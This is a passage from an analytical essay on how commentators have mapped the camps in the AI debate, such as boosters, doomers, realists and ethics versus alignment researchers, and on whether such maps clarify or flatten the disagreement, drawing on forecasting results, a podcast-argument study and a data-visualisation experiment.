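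Forecasts made as late as 2025 were not much more accurate. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most people, yet he predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. If a map had divided "slow" from "fast" at Todd's forecast, someone who predicted 50 percent would have been placed on the fast side even though their forecast was far too low.

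These results count heavily against realists and skeptics who based their view on slow technical progress. On this question, the boosters and doomers of Long's essay were closer to the truth. We can infer much less from the results about whether AI will harm people, who will control it or how quickly institutions will change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known in AI safety, whose 2021 predictions proved remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he later conceded. A realist who worries that AI gives too much power to a few companies can accept all of METR's figures and become more worried because of them.

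Part of the capability question is also still open. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR, however, finds that AI is improving even on tasks that are hard to score. A mapmaker who wants a placement to last should therefore record what a person expects and by when, instead of writing "slow" or "fast" beside a name.

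### Where the mapmakers stand

Most of these mapmakers belong to a camp themselves, and several say so. A declared position doesn't bias a map unless it changes where the mapmaker places other people or leads the mapmaker to ask hard questions of every camp but one.

Schneier and Sanders write "We agree with this group" of the reformers, and their proposals, such as a publicly run alternative to corporate AI, fit that view. A reader can allow for this more easily than for how unevenly they apply their own method, which is to ask whose interests a way of talking serves. They attribute the warriors' views to national security and money. They say a wealthy elite amplifies the doomsayers, and they call the doomsayers' bet on the future misguided. But they attribute the reformers' views to insight into algorithmic oppression and ties to the communities it harms, and don't ask what a reformer might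 gain in grants, jobs or public standing. They claim in their title that all three factions crave power, but they argue this properly for only two.

Hoffman discloses more than any other mapmaker. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, the introduction to *Superagency*, he lists his seat on Microsoft's board, his early support for OpenAI and his years on its board, the AI company he co-founded and his other investments in the field. (His OpenAI shares belong to his nonprofit foundation, according to a spokesperson quoted by Goldman.) He raises the objection that these interests disqualify him, and answers that he invests because he has seen the progress at first hand and believes in it. That explains why he is sincere, and his access probably teaches him things that outsiders don't know, but it can't show that he would weigh bad news as heavily as good.

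Hoffman's map is skewed because it arranges people along a line, which puts him in the sensible middle, between reckless enthusiasts and people who want to stop AI. He is at a corner on the two three-camp maps of 2023. Readers can correct for this once they notice that "bloomer" is defined by temperament, so the term would cover both someone who owns shares in AI companies and someone who wants to break them up.

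Kapoor and colleagues drew their chart to announce a new nonprofit, STABL, and they say it is another way of stating their worldview. It is a fair account of their own position, and they acknowledge that other organisations work in their quadrant. The wording of the axes is less neutral. One measures "taking AI's transformative potential seriously" and the other "taking downstream bottlenecks to AI's impacts seriously". Few people want to score low on taking something seriously, so the top right looks like the right answer before any argument begins. Yet someone in the bottom right may have studied AI's potential seriously and concluded that it is small. If the axes measured how much people expect AI to transform society and how far they expect institutions to slow it down, the top right would be a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

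The names of camps can prejudge a question in the same way. When a reader objected that "realist" and "pragmatist" favoured the people they described, Long replied that they were the least bad options he had found. He wanted a short name that conveyed a focus on near-term harms and offended as few people as possible, and he had tried and abandoned an acronym, SAFEr, for "skeptical, accountable, fair, ethical". The reader suggested "mundane-ist", since these people see AI's dangers as the ordinary dangers of a new technology, but conceded that it wasn't a word. A name that doesn't offend the people it describes will usually flatter them. "Realist" also implies that doomers are unrealistic, which is the point in dispute. Long seems to have had no camp to protect, since when a friend asked which box he was in, he realised that it depended on the day.

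The AI Compass has a pseudonymous developer, whose own position is hard to judge. The labels are the main clue. Disassociated reports that they include a conscientious objector and a doomsday prepper, and the first is much more dignified than the second. Joke labels like these are fair only to people who would recognise themselves in them. Willison was pleased to match the archetype named after him, but Amanda Askell may not welcome being used to represent the True Believer, since the head of her company has complained about people who treat AI as a religion.

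Justen works at a centre for AI journalism funded by Coefficient Giving, and discloses this at the top of the guide. Justen also reports that the funder's former head was married to a co-founder of Anthropic, and that the person in charge of its grants on AI governance sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. The funder might prefer to leave these facts out, and someone trying to protect it would have had little reason to include them. Justen also says that "tribe" isn't meant as a compliment, applies the word to the AI safety camp as well as its rivals, and asks readers not to choose one.

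The guide still gives more detail about the groups closest to its author. Justen describes two networks within AI safety, their quarrels and their doubts about Anthropic, but no disagreement within "Bluesky AI", which appears mainly as a mood of hostility to technology. People usually see more variety in a group they know well than in one they watch from outside, and a funding disclosure doesn't correct for that. One reader named a group that Justen had left out, Catholic ethicists, and suspected that secular writers overlook this group because they don't turn to theology for commentary on AI.

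## Have the maps clarified the disagreement or flattened it?

Even a biased author's map can help readers who had none. Most newspaper readers were in that position in the spring of 2023, when they had just seen experts on AI's harms attack a letter asking companies to slow down. The case for the maps is mostly about what those readers gained, while the case against is about what the maps led them to believe about the people in each camp.

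### The case that they clarified

Readers could make sense of that spring's quarrels with three camps but not with two. Long pointed out that which camp disagrees with the other two depends on the question, so nobody had to suspect bad faith when LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued on the same side. The maps also gave newcomers some names and arguments to start from, and correcting a rough first picture is easier than assembling one from open letters, podcasts and posts.

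The two-camp story persisted despite the maps. In March 2026, Fudan University's page *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) still described one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees AI as an existential threat. The page was introducing a report of the same name from RAND, an American research organisation. In the report, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) start instead with two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI, both of which someone in either camp could want: people must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI systems, and rival powers must remain stable enough to make that possible.

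In an essay reprinted on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders defend their map on different grounds, arguing that people in this debate speak in code and that lawmakers who miss the subtext may miss a policy's real consequences. Two people can support the same licensing law, one because they fear extinction and the other because a licence keeps out competitors. A list of their opinions about AI might not reveal the difference.

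The camps are also real social groups, with loyalties and manners that an account of their beliefs alone would leave out. Matthew Barnett, who thinks the case for slowing AI rests on many uncertain assumptions, writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI start-up. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* relays anecdotes of alignment researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Such questions may be normal in one community, but the people being asked felt interrogated.

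### The case that they flattened

Sorting people into camps reduces each person's answers to many questions to one identity, and the reasons behind the answers are lost first. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to recover those reasons from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long series of interviews with scientists and technologists. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The models then compared optimists with pessimists in pairs to find the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two people settled all the others.

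On existential risk, 40 percent of the root disagreements were over claims about causes and 26 percent were over forecasts, while only 11 percent were over value judgements. One of the pairs was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure. They also disagree about whether the countermeasures that followed earlier technologies are evidence about a danger that allows no second attempt. On most maps LeCun would be a booster and Yampolskiy a doomer, and those labels make their dispute about engineering sound like a difference of temperament.

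The same study shows how much people in the same camp can disagree. Koçak and colleagues found 38 causal stories about existential risk on one side and 32 on the other. Ten of the optimists saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Other optimists argued that AI will lack the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is a product of human design rather than evolution. Rapid progress should worry the first group but not necessarily the second, and labeling them all boosters hides this difference.

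These results are limited because the podcast's guests are not a representative sample of the whole debate, and the method starts by dividing conclusions into optimistic and pessimistic. Speakers also tend to leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer more than two-fifths of the value judgements. Bristow and colleagues do see a conflict of values between ethics and alignment researchers. They say alignment researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers prioritise those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Comparing optimists and pessimists about extinction can't test that claim. In the podcast's much smaller debate about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, so what divides people may depend on the subject.

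Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts and causes, which evidence could narrow, may harden into conflicts of identity. Camp labels can contribute to this, because someone who thinks of a group as "doomers" may never consider its demands. In March 2026 the newspaper Dawn reported on a set of demands that included mandatory labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The demands coincided with an $8 million advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute, whose efforts major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House describe as "AI doomerism". Neither demand requires a belief in doom, and the first is close to the watermarks that Gebru and her co-authors endorsed in 2023.

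According to *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, when coverage is polarised, people are likely to adopt the views of political leaders they trust and reject information that conflicts with those views, even from experts. The same could happen with AI risk, which most people know only from the news.

By showing who is speaking, the maps help readers decide how far to trust a person's word. Someone who can't check a forecast about superintelligence has to rely on somebody, and ought to know who that is. Altman's assurance that his product is safe, for example, counts for less because he sells it. But Yampolskiy also offers an argument, that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. The maps don't help readers judge that argument, because it is equally good or bad whoever makes it and whoever pays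 them.

Critics also complain that the maps reward extreme spokesmen. A mapmaker needs an example for each camp and tends to choose whoever holds its view most purely, so Yudkowsky ends up representing everyone who worries about extinction. The maps did not create this incentive, since TIME published his call for a shutdown before most of them existed. Bristow and colleagues point out that dramatic warnings bring media companies readers, and even credibility, because people tend to see pessimists as intelligent and optimists as naive. But maps prolong the effect, because a chart with Yudkowsky's name on it still serves as a guide to what thousands of other people supposedly think long after a news story about him is old.

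### Would more camps help?

Bristow and colleagues argue that people hold many different views on AI, and a section of their paper is headed "There are more than two camps". To ethics and alignment they add e/acc, security professionals, regulators, start-up investors, open-source developers, libertarians, and people in the poorer countries where most of the world lives. They don't object to maps as such, and they reproduce four by other people as attempts to get beyond two camps, though they know of none that covers the whole field.

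Adding a third and a fourth camp makes a map only slightly more accurate, because four camps still cover only four of the 512 possible combinations of answers to the nine questions. But Bristow and colleagues are more concerned about conflict than inaccuracy, and they think conflict becomes more likely when people sort into groups that exclude each other. Six exclusive camps are no better than two at preventing this, and each person has more outsiders to distrust.

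The key question is whether the groups overlap. A libertarian can also be an open-source developer and work in security, so the identities that Bristow and colleagues list overlap in a way that most maps' camps do not. Suppose a quadrant chart divides people evenly on two unrelated questions. Two people chosen at random fall in the same cell a quarter of the time, but they agree on at least one question three-quarters of the time, because only people in diagonally opposite cells disagree on both. Readers who see the cells as four separate camps can miss this partial agreement. Naming the cells and putting a famous person in each encourages that reading, while labeling the axes clearly and leaving the cells unnamed encourages readers to see two questions instead.

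Much of the paper's advice is about making overlap visible. Bristow and colleagues ask people to speak up when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own, since others may be keeping quiet because they think they are alone. They want researchers to test contested claims where they can, such as the claim that focusing on extinction diverts money and attention from present harms. They also recommend that institutions assign separate concerns to separate teams, that people from different fields work together on particular proposals, and that the public have a say where appropriate. They think the general lessons also apply to the quarrel between accelerationists and more cautious people.

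Their most useful advice for writers is about vocabulary. "Short-term" is a poor name for bias and discrimination, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and it can make the people who study them sound short-sighted. Loss of control may do serious harm within a decade, so calling it "long-term" is misleading too. Reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies.

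Bristow and colleagues' paper also shows how hard it is to do without camps. They ask readers short of time to skip the description of the two stereotypes and go straight to the debunking. Yet they needed several pages for that description, and they use the capitalised names Ethics and Alignment for the rest of the paper.

### What a chart does to its readers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how maps of AI camps affect their readers. The closest evidence comes from party politics, where researchers have found that people overestimate how far apart the two sides are. Tartaglione and de-Wit (2024), in *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions*, tested whether a better chart would correct this. They showed 6,603 people in Britain and the United States real survey data on whether immigration is good for the economy. The British charts compared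 Leave and Remain voters, and the American ones Republicans and Democrats.

Some participants saw a bar chart whose vertical axis covered only a narrow range, which made the gap between the two averages look large. Others saw the same bars on the full scale, or rows of coloured icons that showed how many people on each side had given each answer. A fourth group saw no chart. Everyone then estimated what percentage of the two groups shared the same opinion, and rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that the groups were "two completely different types of people". The American results were:

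| Chart | Estimated overlap (actual figure about 71%) | "Completely different types of people" (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 4.58 |
| Bars, narrow range | 44% | 4.46 |
| Bars, full scale | 54% | 3.71 |
| Icons | 54% | 3.88 |

In the British results too, the narrow chart left people with about the same mistaken impression as no chart, while the two fuller charts corrected part of the error. An earlier experiment by Rutchick and colleagues comes closer to testing a quadrant chart, because a red and blue electoral map cuts a continuous scale in two, as mapmakers do when they divide an axis into "low" and "high". Tartaglione and de-Wit report that people who saw American states in shades of purple, according to how each had voted, stereotyped less and perceived less division than people who saw the usual red and blue.

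*Beyond partisan filters* cites research in which people who focused only on the issues that divide American politicians misjudged those politicians' views. The axes of a camp map are also nearly always questions that divide people, because a question everyone agreed on would put everyone in the same spot. A reader therefore learns where the camps differ but not how much they agree.

The experiment gives people who map the AI debate good reason to show the spread of opinion where they have data on it. It does not show that camp maps make readers see more division than they otherwise would, because even the misleading bar chart did no worse than no chart. But Americans had firm ideas about Republicans and Democrats before the experiment. Someone who has never heard of an AI ethicist has no such ideas, so a map could shape that person's impression more strongly, for better or worse.

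The effects were also limited. The questions told people to answer "based on the graph", participants saw one chart once, and their feelings towards the other side did not change significantly. An incidental result was that the most educated participants perceived the most polarisation. This should concern anyone who writes explainers, because educated people are probably the most likely readers of a guide to AI factions. Researchers could test such guides directly and cheaply by giving some newcomers a quadrant chart and others a list of claims, then asking both groups what share of AI experts worry about both extinction and bias.

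### Recording beliefs instead of membership

In December 2023 Rob Bensinger complained on LessWrong that discussions of AI risk kept returning to whether someone belonged to the "Rightthink Tribe, or the Wrongthink Tribe". As an alternative, he posted an image with a set of questions in *AI Views Snapshots* (Bensinger, 2023) and invited people to share their completed versions. He put his own answers behind a separate link so that they wouldn't influence readers who hadn't yet filled in theirs. He wanted more concrete claims and more probabilities. A form like this can record that someone thinks extinction is unlikely and regulation is urgent without labeling them.

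The drawback is that each form describes only one person, so a newcomer who reads fifty of them still doesn't know which differences matter and may well end up sorting the forms into groups. Bensinger himself drew a map in June 2024, one of the four that Bristow and colleagues reproduce.

In *Five Worlds of AI* (April 2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sorted possible futures by asking whether AI progress will stall, and if not, whether civilisation will remain recognisable. If progress stalls, the result is AI-Fizzle. A recognisable civilisation may be mostly better off (Futurama) or worse off (AI-Dystopia), and an unrecognisable one may be a paradise run by benevolent machines (Singularia) or the end of humanity (Paperclipalypse). They also describe what each world would mean for policy. In Futurama, for example, governments would mostly need to stop a few companies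 or states from monopolising AI, while in Paperclipalypse only a worldwide, militarily enforced halt might help.

People can spread their probability across several futures instead of choosing one. Someone can give Futurama 40 percent and Paperclipalypse 10 percent, then change both numbers next month. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 245 people have done something like this. Their combined forecast in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gave 29.9 percent to Futurama, 26.3 percent to AI-Dystopia and 18.3 percent to Singularia, which leaves about a quarter for the other two. Although this avoids sorting people into camps that a map may have invented, it can just as easily hide real ones. Futurama would get about 30 percent whether every forecaster gave it 30 percent or three in ten were certain of it and the rest ruled it out.

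Sorting futures does not remove value judgements either. Aaronson and Barak make the same technical assumptions for Futurama and AI-Dystopia, and they accept that people might disagree about which of the two a given future is. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson replied that it depended on whether you consider life as a cyborg "heaven, hell, or neither". The second commenter on the post had already used the worlds to sort people into two camps. It was no wonder the camps agreed on nothing, the commenter wrote, because one worries about Futurama versus AI-Dystopia and the other about Singularia versus Paperclipalypse.

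### One disagreement, described twice

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, described superintelligence arriving within a few years, while "AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that change would be gradual. The two are easy to present as opposing camps. Prospect contrasts "AI prophets like Kokotajlo" with Narayanan and Kapoor, whom it introduces as Princeton computer scientists with an important but "much less hyped" paper.

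That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and to their surprise they failed to find any. In November they published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement. It uses "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Taken as separate questions, the dispute looks like this:

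| Question | *AI 2027* | "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI a normal technology before strong AGI? | Broadly, yes | Yes |
| Would strong AGI within a decade be normal? | No | No |
| Will it arrive within a decade? | More likely than not | No |
| What limits progress towards it? | Mainly how soon AI can automate AI research | The need to learn from use in the real world |
| Can other controls make up for unsolved alignment? | For weaker systems only | They will help to manage the impact |
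| Should today's AI run critical systems by itself? | No | No |

The camp version leaves out every row where the answers match, including the last, which governments could act on now. It also leaves out changes in people's views. Between April and November, the three *AI 2027* authors pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years, to 2030, 2033 and 2035, and no map would have shown it. A camp also can't turn out to be wrong in the way a recorded belief can. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts, that forecast failed within a year, because by June 2026 Morris could cite AI's solutions to long-standing mathematical problems.

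Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project have also broken the dispute into parts. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six theses, among them that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that society needn't prepare for risks that are not immediate. A reader could accept the first thesis and reject the third, expecting offices to adopt AI slowly but wanting governments to prepare early because institutions are slow.

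But the list of questions leaves out why the answers go together. Someone who thinks AI must learn from the real world will tend to expect strong AGI later, read less into benchmark scores and put more trust in safeguards outside the system. Knowing this makes each row of the table easier to understand. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a "middle ground" between the two accounts is hard to find, and say that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another. Averaging the two sides row by row could produce a set of answers that nobody has a reason to hold.

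The table also gives every question the same weight and leaves out what each side will work on. Two groups that agree on eleven points may still lobby for different laws if one thinks the twelfth will decide humanity's future. Narayanan and Kapoor evidently wanted something quicker to grasp. A year after the joint statement, Kapoor and colleagues introduced their new organisation with a quadrant chart. The chart shows where the organisation's founders stand, but not that two of them had signed a list of agreements with Kokotajlo.
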